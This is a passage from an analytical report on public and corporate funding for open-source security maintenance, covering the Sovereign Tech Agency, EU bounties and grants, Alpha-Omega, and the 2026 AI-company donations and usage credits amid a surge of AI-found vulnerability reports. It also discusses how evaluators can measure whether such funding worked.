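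Applicants meet the expertise criterion only if they belong to the community around the software or have its endorsement. Jia Tan would have passed this test, but might have found it harder to sign a contract under a false name.

The first review takes up to ten weeks. A programme manager then works with the applicants to turn the proposal into a defined set of tasks, and outside experts comment before the agency makes its final choice. This stage takes up to eight more weeks. Lührsen and colleagues found little public information on how the agency picks these experts or what part they play. Legal checks and drafting the contract take up to another eight weeks, so the whole process lasts about six months. It took longer in 2025, when parliament hadn't passed a budget before the federal election and the agency warned applicants to expect a delay of several months.

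A six-month wait between application and contract is reasonable for planned maintenance but much too long for an emergency. If curl's maintainers had applied when they stopped taking security reports in July 2026, they could have expected a contract around January.

The agency uses a service agreement, under which it buys defined work and the project invoices it at agreed milestones. Contracts run for 6 to 24 months and have no upper limit on value (Domenech Burin, 2026, *Building a Method*). Most are worth between €200,000 and €1 million, according to Lührsen and colleagues. A service agreement lets the agency hire individuals and companies as well as charities, whereas many private donors can support only non-profits. The recipient needs a legal entity, so some communities created a temporary one to receive the money.

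The recipients whom Lührsen and colleagues interviewed mostly found the paperwork reasonable. They write a progress report for each milestone and a summary at the end, and they decide whom to hire and what to pay. The agency doesn't check hours, which one maintainer thought sensible because no outsider can judge how long such work should take. Some projects still had trouble hiring people in time or fitting their work to the agency's annual budget.

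Milestones suit work that a project can list in advance, such as fixing a hundred old bugs. They are harder to write for triage, because nobody knows months ahead how many security reports will arrive. It is also harder to invoice for keeping someone available in case a serious report comes in.

### How much money, and for how many projects

By November 2026 the fund had provided €39 million to more than 110 projects, according to Domenech Burin, who works at the agency. That is an average of about €355,000 per project. Older sources give lower counts. Groh and Krakenbürger, in *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, reported €23.5 million for over 60 technologies in November 2024, while Lührsen and colleagues list more than 30 projects since mid-2023.

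The counts differ mostly because they cover different dates. The one that starts in mid-2023 also leaves out the nine projects in the pilot round, which began in November 2022. The units differ too. PyPI has received money in two rounds, and one contract with the OpenJS Foundation covers work on several JavaScript projects, so a count of contracts would differ from a count of projects or technologies. The €355,000 is therefore an average per project, and some projects received their money over more than one contract.

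Between March 2023 and November 2024, the fund received over 500 applications for work worth more than €114 million, nearly five times what it had invested since it began.

### What the contracts bought

The fund paid for developers to classify and fix 122 known bugs in curl and to add options for newer versions of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. Clearing a backlog is useful, but it doesn't give a project anyone to handle new reports. At its May 2026 rate, curl would receive 122 security reports in about four months.

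PyPI's first contract paid mainly for new features, which are harder to call upkeep, although some may have made the whole Python ecosystem safer. A later contract, from the end of 2025, paid for systematic security analysis and experimental development. RubyGems, the equivalent service for Ruby, used its money to make the service more reliable and to reduce its maintainers' repetitive work through automation, clearer tools and safer default settings. Such work may be the best use of a temporary contract, because automation keeps saving time after the contract ends.

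The OpenJS Foundation spread its contract across many projects by paying for security training, audits, and shared systems to build and test software. It also made an inventory so that it could retire inactive projects responsibly. One team can do such work for dozens of small projects, each with too little work for a €50,000 contract of its own.

Some contracts pay for work that looks closer to what a company might buy. On 2 December 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026) announced money to help FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, handle important enterprise workloads. Firms with such workloads have their own reasons to pay for this work. However, one project with commercial ties told Lührsen and colleagues that public money with a set purpose let it put neglected work ahead of work that would sell.

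The fund began paying for work on Log4j after the Log4Shell disaster of 2021. Contributions to the project jumped after the disaster and then fell. They rose again in 2023 and 2024, when the fund paid the maintainers to work on compatibility, documentation and routine upkeep. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this second rise would have happened without the money, but the maintainers themselves cited it as an example of the funding's effect.

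The main weakness of these contracts is that they are temporary. One project told Lührsen and colleagues that it had spent its whole contract on keeping its staff and now needed to find €300,000 a year. Others expected the benefits to last, especially from better documentation. A few developers used the experience to get prestigious jobs elsewhere, which could leave a project without the person it had just paid to learn the code. The fund therefore suits projects with a backlog of work, people ready to do it and some way of coping when the contract ends.

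### Paying a person instead of a project

Many maintainers look after several small libraries, none of which needs €50,000 of work in a year. The Sovereign Tech Agency reported in *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship* (2025) that, in a 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers, one in three received no pay for their open-source work and another 30% earned too little from it to live on. The agency's fellowship pays such maintainers directly, as freelancers or as its own employees. Applicants to the pilot had to contribute to at least three projects and maintain at least one.

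The Sovereign Tech Fellowship's first cohort, in 2025, had six maintainers. In 2026 there are 14 fellows, now including community managers and technical writers, according to hugovk in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. The work hugovk lists for the first year ranges from releasing a new version of Python to reporting 67 accounts to GitHub for spam, abuse or other inauthentic activity, a necessary task that few people would think to put in a contract.

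The fellowship also allows flexible hours. Matthias (2026), in *Sovereign Tech Fellowship for Freedesktop Tasks*, describes working very limited hours in 2025, while finishing a PhD, and many more in the second half of 2026. Matthias maintains the shared specifications that let applications work across different Linux desktops, and is using the time to improve procedures and work through a large backlog of bug reports and proposed changes. People who report bugs now get answers much faster, which Matthias hopes will eventually attract new co-maintainers.

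A fellowship suits someone who already does essential work and mainly lacks paid time. The rest of the community doesn't have to set up a legal entity or agree on milestones. But a fellowship can make a project depend even more on one person, whose pay is temporary. Under the pilot's rules, a maintainer who devoted all their time to one essential library couldn't apply. The programme also has only 14 places for all of open source, while hundreds of important Python packages alone appear to have a single maintainer.

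### Sending help instead of money

The Sovereign Tech Agency runs a Resilience programme for maintainers who don't want to manage money. It pays outside specialists to do the work. The agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience* page lists three services: direct contributions to a project's code and documentation, security audits, and bounties. In an audit, commissioned experts search a defined part of a project's code for flaws. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, arranges the audits for the agency.

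Until 2026 the German company Neighbourhoodie made the direct contributions. It fixed known problems, wrote tests and automated releases for projects including PHP, Log4j and systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems. Applicants fill in a form, and the contractor works out what the project needs. The maintainers still have to explain their code to the contractor and review its work, so they need some spare time at the start to benefit from the help.

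The programme is weakest at setting priorities. Eligible projects join in order of application, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience FAQ*, and then wait until the service they want has capacity. A badly neglected encryption library that applies in June therefore waits behind a less important project that applied in May. The projects receive no money except for fixing flaws found through a bounty. Unless an audited project gets help from another programme, its volunteers must use their own time to fix whatever the auditors find.

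Because the Sovereign Tech Agency uses contractors, it may also have to replace them. It recently put direct contributions and audits out to tender again, offering two new framework agreements of up to four years. Neighbourhoodie announced in July that it wasn't selected (*NH:STA — Series Finale*, 2026). It had helped 16 named projects since 2023 and says more companies will now do this kind of work. More contractors should shorten the queue, but the new ones will have to learn code that Neighbourhoodie's developers already knew.

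### Bounties and the people who have to answer them

Bounties are the riskiest of the three services, and the agency commissioned a study before relying on them heavily. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, by Ellis and Bollampalli, draws on 62 interviews, data from thousands of GitHub repositories, and 980 public reports from the Internet Bug Bounty, a company-funded programme that rewards people who find flaws in selected open-source projects. It concludes that bounties can help a mature project with good security practices but can do more harm than good at a struggling one.

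A bounty pays only for results, whereas an auditor gets the same fee however many flaws they find. Daniel Stenberg told Ellis and Bollampalli in 2024 that curl's bounty had turned up more vulnerabilities than its audits, at a far lower cost. But bounties also attract people who send in many weak reports and hope that one pays. The maintainers have to read these reports, because only someone who knows the code can reliably judge them. Bounties also bring in few regular helpers. Of the 340 people in the data who had earned a reward, 61% had submitted only one successful report.

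Ellis and Bollampalli also warn that volunteers may resent doing unpaid repairs while strangers are paid for reporting the faults. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) studies huntr, a bounty platform that rewards the finder of a valid flaw once the project has patched it. The finder's payment therefore depends on the maintainers' work.

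The German programme tries to avoid these problems. It offers a bounty only once a project is ready for one, pays the project for each flaw it fixes, and uses the bounty platform YesWeHack to help with triage. At one point the agency was paying for seven public programmes, with rewards of up to €10,000, according to YesWeHack's *Hacking for €10k rewards and a secure open source ecosystem*. But it pays projects only for confirmed flaws. At the rate curl was confirming reports in the spring of 2026, a project would be paid for roughly one report in six or seven, and would depend on YesWeHack to screen out most of the others.

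Some of the study's statistical conclusions are less reliable than its interview findings. Ellis and Bollampalli divided active projects into three equal groups by how fast they dealt with published vulnerabilities, then tried to predict each project's group from its maintenance record. Their best model was right about 40% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. This is a weak correlation between good maintenance and security, though they call it a clear one.

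They also suggest aiming bounties at mature projects that are slow to identify vulnerabilities. But the delay they measured runs from a flaw's publication to the day somebody opens an issue about it in the project. Automated scanners can shorten that delay without a reward because the flaw is already public, whereas a bounty pays people to look for unpublished flaws.

The advice to add a bounty last, after other security work, has held up better, but later events suggest it was too optimistic. Ellis and Bollampalli presented curl as a project experienced enough to cope with bad reports. Curl ended its rewards less than two years after the interviews. A government that starts a bounty now should assume that reports take almost no effort to produce, and pay for enough triage before it offers a reward.

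### The European Union's bounties and small grants

The European Commission began paying for open-source security in 2015 with EU-FOSSA, a pilot project that members of the European Parliament had proposed after Heartbleed. The project audited the Apache web server and the password manager KeePass after a public survey on which software to examine. Felix Reda, one of the politicians behind the project, later joined the campaign for the German fund.

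A second phase, EU-FOSSA 2, offered bounties for 15 projects used in EU institutions, according to HackerOne, which ran some of the bounty programmes. In January 2021 the Commission started three more programmes through the platform Intigriti. Intigriti says that within weeks researchers had reported three critical vulnerabilities in one project and at least one high-severity flaw in each of the three, and that the projects quickly patched them. These platforms sell bounty programmes, so they have an incentive to publicise good results. The Commission still uses bounties, and its current programmes cover Jenkins, Nextcloud and BIND 9, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, according to YesWeHack (2026).

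A bounty of this kind makes sense for a public body that wants to find flaws in software it runs. Projects don't have to apply, but they do have to deal with the reports. Choosing software by what officials use also misses libraries inside other programs, such as Log4j. The rewards go to people who find flaws, so a project with one tired volunteer could end up with more repairs to make and no extra help.

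The Commission's grants reach many more projects. It finances NGI Zero, a group of funds run by a coalition of non-profits under the Dutch foundation NLnet. A first grant is usually between €5,000 and €50,000, while the German contracts start at about €50,000. The coalition has supported over a thousand projects, according to NLnet's *44 Digital Commons Projects Selected for NGI Zero Grants*, and its Commons Fund opened a new call every two months.

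In the call that closed in February 2026, NLnet chose 60 projects from 599 proposals and announced them in August. About one in ten proposals succeeded, and applicants waited about six months, as long as it normally takes to get a German contract worth many times more. If each proposal took two days to write, the 539 unsuccessful ones took 1,078 working days, or almost five years of one person's time. That is a lot for a community short of time, even if some applicants reused their proposals elsewhere.

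Few of the 60 projects are ordinary upkeep. They include an open-source graphics processor, a handheld radio messenger and an attempt to open up the protocols in modern wheelchairs. One exception is AsmJit, a library that other software uses to generate machine code. Its grant is partly meant to make it easier to maintain. NGI Zero suits someone with a useful idea and a few months to build it, though a project that succeeds may then need upkeep too. The programme can also pay for a small, well-defined repair, but counting all its grants as maintenance funding would greatly overestimate how much maintenance Europe pays for.

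NLnet has since started another fund, *Restack*, whose first call ran from 3 September to 3 November 2026. It is meant to mature and scale shared technology that is already in operation, so it could come closer to funding maintenance, depending on which projects it selects.

### Who gets left out when projects have to apply

Programmes that rely on open applications can miss the most overworked maintainers. Lührsen and colleagues acknowledge that the German process may favour projects with good networks and communication skills. Foundations support several of the larger recipients, including FreeBSD, GNOME and OpenJS.

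Up to November 2024, the average submission asked for about €228,000, but the average technology in the fund's portfolio had received about €390,000. The gap also suggests that larger organisations may have been better at winning contracts, though there are less troubling explanations. Some technologies had more than one contract, the agency invited some projects itself, and programme managers may have added tasks while negotiating the work.

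The agency also does more than most funders to make up for weak applications. Applicants don't need to submit a finished plan, because a programme manager helps to define the work. At first the agency mostly approached projects itself, using research, expert advice and surveys. It has also contacted maintainers after reading their public appeals for help. This outreach takes a lot of staff time and depends on whose appeals the staff happen to see. As more projects have applied unprompted, the agency has come to scout mainly in areas that its applicants don't cover.

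Not knowing that a fund exists can be as much of an obstacle as the application form. Hall (2026), in *SparkleShare Finds Funding—and an Unintended Lesson for Open Source*, takes the revival of SparkleShare, a file-sharing program, as evidence that grants can rescue struggling projects if their maintainers can find the funding.

The available evidence doesn't show how many projects the German process misses. Lührsen and colleagues carried out 38 interviews: 18 with funded projects, 12 with the agency's staff, and eight with policy experts, independent developers and members of the civic technology community. They did not set out to interview unsuccessful applicants or maintainers who never applied. People who won contracts found the process manageable, but people who gave up partway through the form might not have.

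The agency could test the objection against an independent list of critical and neglected projects, such as the 730 Python packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues selected. It could check how many of the maintainers had heard of the fund, how many had applied and how many had received money. If most had never heard of it, the agency would need more scouting or publicity. If many had abandoned an application, a shorter form would help more.

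A programme could also let people other than maintainers put projects forward. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* for a planned EU-wide fund, the Sovereign Tech Agency invited anyone to name up to three important projects by 30 November 2026 and explain why they matter. The survey wasn't an application and promised no money, but a user could complete it for a maintainer who had no time.

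## Pooled funds from companies and foundations

Companies that rely on the same software can also pay into a shared fund. This partly solves the free-riding problem, because a dozen large firms can agree to split a cost that none of them would pay alone. Large technology companies set up two such funds for open-source security, one in 2014 and one in 2022. AI developers began paying into the second in 2026.

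### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

The Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative less than three weeks after Heartbleed became public. Its first twelve corporate backers were AWS, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Rackspace and VMware. According to press reports at the time, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or at least $3.6 million in total. The sum was small for companies of that size but far more than the $2,000 a year OpenSSL received in donations.

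At OpenSSL, the initiative paid for two full-time developers, a code audit and the project's first face-to-face meeting. Donations paid for another two developers. GnuPG's main developer, Werner Koch, got a single grant of $60,000 in 2015. The initiative also funded work that could help many projects, such as reproducible builds, which let anyone check that a program matches its published source code.

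In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the initiative into the new OpenSSF. The badge scheme and the censuses continued there.

### How much OpenSSL improved

Walden measured OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed with a method called regression discontinuity. It fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after, then measures the gap between them:

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

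Here y is the quantity being measured, t is the month and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. α is the level just before the cutoff, τ is the jump, β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the change in trend and ε is the error. With the cutoff at April 2014, α was about 46 commits a month and τ about 122, so commits rose to nearly 170 a month. The number of monthly contributors rose from about 7 to 21.

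The project also found far more of its own flaws. It published about four vulnerabilities a year before Heartbleed and 91 between 2014 and 2016, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. The rate then fell to about seven a year, and the flaws were less severe on average. By late 2019 OpenSSL had more than three times as many automated tests as it had at the time of Heartbleed, and most of the improvements to its code had lasted.

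Some of the measured improvement in code quality reflects only a change of layout. OpenSSL reformatted all its code in February 2015, the month Walden chose as the cutoff by looking for a break in the graphs and then checking it against the project's history.

It's also hard to say how much the money contributed, because volunteers joined after Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous. One of them, Rich Salz of the internet company Akamai, helped to modernise how the project worked. Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of the code. Activity began to rise immediately after Heartbleed, before a newly hired developer could have done much. Comparing OpenSSL with a similar library that got the publicity but no grant might separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, but no such library existed.

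OpenSSL's recovery shows that a badly neglected project can improve within two years and stay better for at least three more, but it isn't evidence that the same money would rescue an obscure project. The audit probably contributed little to the recovery, since OpenSSL credits the audit team with finding only one of its published vulnerabilities.

### Security staff at software foundations

Google and Microsoft set up Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, and AWS later joined. "Alpha" stands for close work with a few important organisations, and "Omega" for automated work across thousands of small projects. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 20 grants to 15 organisations that year, averaging $227,445.

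| Purpose | 2024 grants | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | 63% | A full-time security developer for Python |
| Package registries | $662,400 | 15% | Proof of where Homebrew's packages were built |
| Audits and repairs | $626,500 | 14% | An audit of part of FreeBSD |
| Experiments | $400,000 | 9% | A video decoder in a safer language |

Alpha-Omega spent another $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements, according to OpenSSF (2026). By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). But Alpha-Omega put its grants up to the end of 2024 at nearly $8.6 million, and adding the 2025 spending still leaves more than $5 million unexplained. This may be partly because Alpha-Omega has, since 2024, counted money in the year when recipients use it. The figures for 2024 alone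 also differ, with OpenSSF giving "nearly $6 million" and the annual report $4.5 million.

Staff get the largest share because Alpha-Omega found that security improves most when it becomes somebody's job. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, started its security programme in 2022 with $460,000 from the fund. Before that, three part-time volunteers dealt with problems as they came in. The grant paid for a full-time security engineer and a software engineer, who analysed the most likely attacks on Rust and built tools to detect malicious packages.

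Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, used to need four people for a security release covering three supported versions. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment* reports that one funded engineer now handles it because the project automated much of the process. Node.js also resolved 96 security reports in 2024, but the reduction from four people to one is the more useful figure because it shows that the grant saved volunteers' time. The project may need those volunteers back if the grant ends.

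The recipients wrote these accounts, and most would like another grant. The Rust Foundation states in *Strengthening Rust Security with Alpha-Omega* that it could not have reached its security milestones without the money. This is plausible because the programme began with the fund's first grant, but nobody has tested the claim.

A security engineer also makes other funders' spending more effective. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a second audit of the Python Package Index, completed in 2026. According to PyPI (2026), an engineer whose post Alpha-Omega supports could then quickly fix the problems the auditors found.

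### Which projects the fund can reach

Alpha-Omega doesn't try to rank important projects. Its leaders argue that nobody needs to know whether Node.js is more critical than Python, because both clearly deserve consideration. The fund looks for organisations that can start work quickly and already know how to hire and manage security experts. This keeps its own costs low, and more than 91% of donations go to recipients.

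But the most neglected projects can't meet this test. xz Utils had no organisation behind it to hire or manage an engineer. A fund that pays foundations may still help such projects indirectly, for example by making a package registry safer for everyone who uses it.

The "Omega" half of the plan was meant to reach small projects directly, but it went badly at first. In 2024 contractors scanned more than 9,000 packages and reported just over 70 bugs. Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread good security practices among small projects, but their maintainers made clear they didn't want "even more work". Many were already working nights and weekends, and the fund concluded that money wouldn't solve the problem quickly.

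It then tried a more personal approach with Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs that relies on more than 700 other packages. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of these and wrote to the people who ran them. Seven had replied by the end of the year, and most of those were happy to accept improvements. Many were less interested in money than in attention, feedback and code from people who used their work.

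A similar study of Jenkins, which automates the building and testing of software, found serious new bugs in 12 of its 172 dependencies. In seven, the dependency's maintainers had already fixed the bugs, so Jenkins only needed to update its copy. Three others were abandoned and might need replacing. Only two needed new fixes from their maintainers. A funder that counted all 12 would have greatly overestimated how many needed a grant.

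In 2025 the fund also began paying for "rapid security reviews" of more than 20 projects, including the image library libpng and the database SQLite. The reviews are meant to take the reviewer and the project less than a couple of hours each, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025). Such a short review will miss subtle flaws, but an overworked maintainer might agree to it.

### The Hex audit and the surge that followed

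Hex is the package registry for the related programming languages Erlang, Elixir and Gleam. Thousands of organisations use it in live systems, but it had no comprehensive outside audit until 2026. Alpha-Omega paid for that audit through the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the non-profit that supports these languages.

Two security firms, Paraxial.io and zentrust partners, examined the registry and the programs that connect to it. They looked for realistic attacks, such as tampering with another user's package. The Hex team describes several serious findings in *Hex.pm Security Audit* (Meadows-Jönsson and Männchen, 2026). One flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's machines under certain conditions, and another let someone with a limited access key gain broader permissions.

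The team fixed most of the problems while the auditors were still working, and both firms tested the repairs. *Hex Package Manager Penetration Test* (Lubas, 2026) dates Paraxial's draft report to 18 February and the last recorded repair to 3 April, just over six weeks later. The team kept an older login method and left two-factor login optional, because some existing programs couldn't yet use the replacement.

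As an audit, this went very well. Then, at a conference in April, the developer Peter Ullrich used AI to look for flaws in the wider Erlang ecosystem and found one. Ullrich and Jonatan Männchen, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's security chief, kept looking and found more. The number of vulnerabilities reported to the foundation rose from one in January to 80 in August, according to its *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026).

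The audit had covered Hex itself, not the thousands of packages that people download from it. Alpha-Omega quickly made another grant for security engineers to scan packages and help maintainers fix problems. The engineers have now checked the core software and 100 of the 1,000 most used packages. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third ordinary bugs and a third false leads.

The foundation does all this with the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff. If full-time means 160 hours a month, they have about 2.6 hours for each of August's 80 vulnerabilities. In that time they must coordinate with the maintainer, check the repair and write the public warning, as well as discard the findings that weren't vulnerabilities. The foundation says this isn't enough staff, and the grant will last only a few months.

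Drupal, a system for running websites, also has a temporary grant. Alpha-Omega is funding several part-time engineers there for six months. In the first five months, they helped the project deal with 256 security advisories. The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative* describes the same bottleneck as at Hex: AI can produce findings faster than volunteers can check and resolve them.

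### GitHub's fund and the private foundations

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller amounts to many more projects. Maintainers take a three-week security course and get access to experts and to one another. In the round that began in April 2026, each project received $10,000 in cash, access to GitHub's AI coding assistant and $100,000 in credits for Azure, the cloud service run by GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

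The fund has supported 138 projects with more than 200 maintainers, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Participants have published 191 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords or access keys. Removing a leaked key is a clear improvement, but the 191 vulnerabilities are harder to judge because GitHub doesn't say how many it would have expected without the course.

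At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours of work, or two and a half full-time weeks. It can compensate a volunteer for taking the course, but it won't pay anyone to handle reports for the rest of the year. The credits have ten times the face value, but a small library that needs little computing may never use most of them.

Two American foundations, Ford and Sloan, have mostly funded research into the problem. Ford supported Nadia Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges* (2016), which drew wide attention to how few people maintain shared software. A joint Ford and Sloan programme later supported Champion and Hill's study of neglected Debian packages. Sloan has also funded software for scientists, including the Jupyter notebook system.

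Foundations like these don't sell software, so they can back a project that no large company uses or pay for an evaluation that might embarrass a sponsor. However, they have other causes to support, and funding research doesn't get security reports answered.

### The AI companies' money in 2026

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with AI-generated security reports. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The foundation names seven donors: Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google DeepMind has the same parent company as Google, so the money came from five corporate groups.

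The $12.5 million was more than half of everything Alpha-Omega had granted in four years, and would pay for about 55 more grants at the average size of those it made in 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF could help with triage.

Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists three commitments: up to $100 million in usage credits, $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The donation to Apache equalled about 63% of its total income for 2024.

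Both announcements may include the same $2.5 million from Anthropic. AWS gave $2.5 million of the $12.5 million, and if all five corporate groups gave equal shares, Anthropic also gave $2.5 million. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, doesn't say whether Anthropic's $2.5 million in April was a second gift, so a total of the year's donations could count the same money twice.

The $100 million consists of usage credits, which are prepaid allowances for running a company's model. Projects can't use them to pay salaries, and the donor probably values them at its list price, which may be well above what they cost to provide. The total also depends on how much people use, because the commitment is for "up to" $100 million. The recipients include Apple, JPMorgan Chase and more than 40 organisations outside the main partnership, which Anthropic invites to scan "both first-party and open-source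 systems". Some of the credits will therefore pay for companies to check their own private code. The cash for open-source organisations came to $4 million.

### Whether credits relieve the shortage of reviewers

Zemlin makes a reasonable case for free access. Most volunteers can't afford the best security tools, as large companies can, so without help they would fall further behind. The models can also propose repairs. Zemlin reports that Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but came to consider some AI-written patches "pretty good".

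So far, though, finding flaws has gone much faster than checking them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months its models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important projects. Its reviewers had checked only about 6,000, and Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could count only 217 flaws fixed because of Glasswing. The true number may be higher, since projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing them and need time to act on recent reports. Even several times 217 would be a small share of the possible vulnerabilities the models found.

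Checking the remaining 23,000 or so findings would take about 46,000 hours at two hours each, the low end of Christopher Robinson's estimate for a maintainer. That is about 29 years of full-time work for one person, at 1,600 hours a year. At eight hours each, it would take 115 years. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Glasswing's $4 million in cash would pay for 20 years of work. These figures are rough, and many findings will turn out to be quick to dismiss, but the cash seems too small for the amount of work that the credits could create.

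In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that opt in. It sends them reports that no human has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves. A project with a paid security engineer can benefit from this, while an overwhelmed volunteer can decline, but an attacker with a similar model could still find the flaws in the volunteer's code.

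Credits would ease the shortage if projects used them to make each report quicker to check. A model could reproduce the fault, look for duplicates and test a proposed repair before a maintainer looked at the report. If that cut the time per finding from two hours to half an hour, the 23,000 findings would take about seven years of work instead of 29. Someone would still have to build these tools and fit them to each project. Drupal's funded team has built one that sorts about 40,000 old security emails and flags duplicates, according to Alpha-Omega. It runs on the team's own computers to keep the emails private, so it doesn't need credits from an AI company.

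A project should therefore take the credits if it already has a paid reviewer. Otherwise, cash to pay a reviewer would be more useful, even if it were worth much less than the credits.

### What the sponsors bring, and what they get

Google, Microsoft and AWS employ many people who understand software security, and some of them help to run Alpha-Omega. Five of the seven people on Alpha-Omega's listed leadership team work for those three companies. One of the other two is Mirko Swillus, who used to run Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. As of 2024, the leadership had made every significant decision unanimously. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) defends having so few companies in charge as a way to make decisions efficiently.

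Alpha-Omega's money arrived quickly when reports surged at the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, whereas a German contract normally takes about six months. A fund with a dozen stakeholders and public consultations would probably have been slower.

Sponsors can also steer the money towards work they need themselves. In 2024 Alpha-Omega helped to pay for a RubyGems feature that lets companies manage their packages through a shared account. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, described the feature as especially valuable for large organisations such as AWS, which became its first user. The feature improves security by giving companies better control over who can change a package, and Ruby Central hoped that such features might eventually bring in revenue. But AWS could have paid for it directly, and a more independent fund might have asked it to.

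This one example doesn't show that sponsors routinely favour themselves. Many of the fund's choices, such as Python and the Linux kernel, would appear on almost anyone's list, because the sponsors depend on much the same software as everybody else. The greater risk is that they overlook software that matters to hospitals or local governments but not to cloud companies, because it has no obvious advocate on the leadership team.

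AI companies have a different interest, because they sell tools that could do some of the work. If Alpha-Omega published its spending on staff and AI tools each year, outsiders could compare it with 2024, when 63% went to staff, and see whether the new sponsors were changing its priorities. In 2026 the fund has still been paying for people, including the engineers at Hex and Drupal and a new one at the Rust Foundation.

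## Measuring whether the money worked

A funder can usually show what its money bought. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for work on 122 known bugs in curl, and anyone can check the project's records to see how many its developers fixed. It is harder to show that curl became safer, and harder still to show that volunteers wouldn't have fixed the bugs anyway.

Evaluators therefore distinguish between outputs, outcomes and additionality. An output is what the contract delivers, such as a fixed bug or a finished audit. An outcome is the effect of that output, such as quicker repairs or fewer successful attacks. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the funding. For project i it is

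τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

where Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with the grant and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome without it. Suppose a project takes 50 days on average to repair a serious flaw, and 20 days in the year after a grant. If a new volunteer would have cut the average to 30 days anyway, the grant saved 10 days, not 30. Nobody can observe the 30 days, because the project did get the grant. This unobserved alternative is the counterfactual, and evaluators have to estimate it from something else.

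### Turning a goal into a metric

The Sovereign Tech Agency funds work too varied for any single measure to suit all of it. Domenech Burin explains in *Building a Method* that the agency works out separate measures for each contract, using a method from software engineering called Goal-Question-Metric. An evaluator reads the contract and states its goal, writes a question whose answer would show whether the project met that goal, and only then picks data that could answer it.

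At curl, the goal was to reduce the maintenance backlog. The question was whether the funded work helped resolve the accumulated bugs. The metrics were the number of closed issues (entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests) and the median time to resolve one. Setting the goal first, then the question, then the metrics stops an evaluator from starting with whatever data is easiest to download.

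A metric chosen to answer a sensible question can still get worse when a grant succeeds. Suppose a project normally closes 40 issues a quarter, each within ten days, and uses a grant to close another 60 that are five years old. The project has done what the funder wanted, but its median resolution time has risen from under ten days to five years. The number of closed issues would reflect the work better, although a project can also close hundreds of old issues by declaring them out of date.

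Counts of disclosed vulnerabilities are just as ambiguous. Domenech Burin warns that a rise may reflect better detection and disclosure rather than worse security, as it did at OpenSSL after Heartbleed. A fall in commits can mean that a project needs less upkeep. At RubyGems, the agency aimed to improve maintainers' quality of life, but one of its metrics is again the time taken to resolve issues, which maintainers could shorten by working every weekend.

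Cailean Osborne and three colleagues, one of whom works at the agency, discuss related problems in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source*. An evaluator who checks only whether a project reached its milestones may be measuring compliance instead of impact. A project that knows which metric counts may also work towards it and neglect everything else. Comparing totals between projects is unreliable, because one developer may record a day's work as a single commit and another as twenty. Osborne and colleagues prefer to compare each project with its own past. They also want evaluators to consider more than the code, including burnout among maintainers and costs to users, and to allow more than three years for some effects to appear.

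There is reason to be wary of claims that each euro or grant recipient had a large multiplier effect. For example, Gartner Consulting surveyed 291 projects funded by Next Generation Internet, the European Commission programme behind NLnet's grants, and calculated that each funded person had supported a community of about 50 contributors. The calculation assumed 1.5 recipients per project, which implies an average community of about 75 people per project, yet only 15% of projects reported more than 50. A few very large communities could explain the average, but many of their members would probably have been there without the grant. The programme can't easily produce a better estimate because it has no central record of how much each project received, when and for what.

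### What the recipients reported

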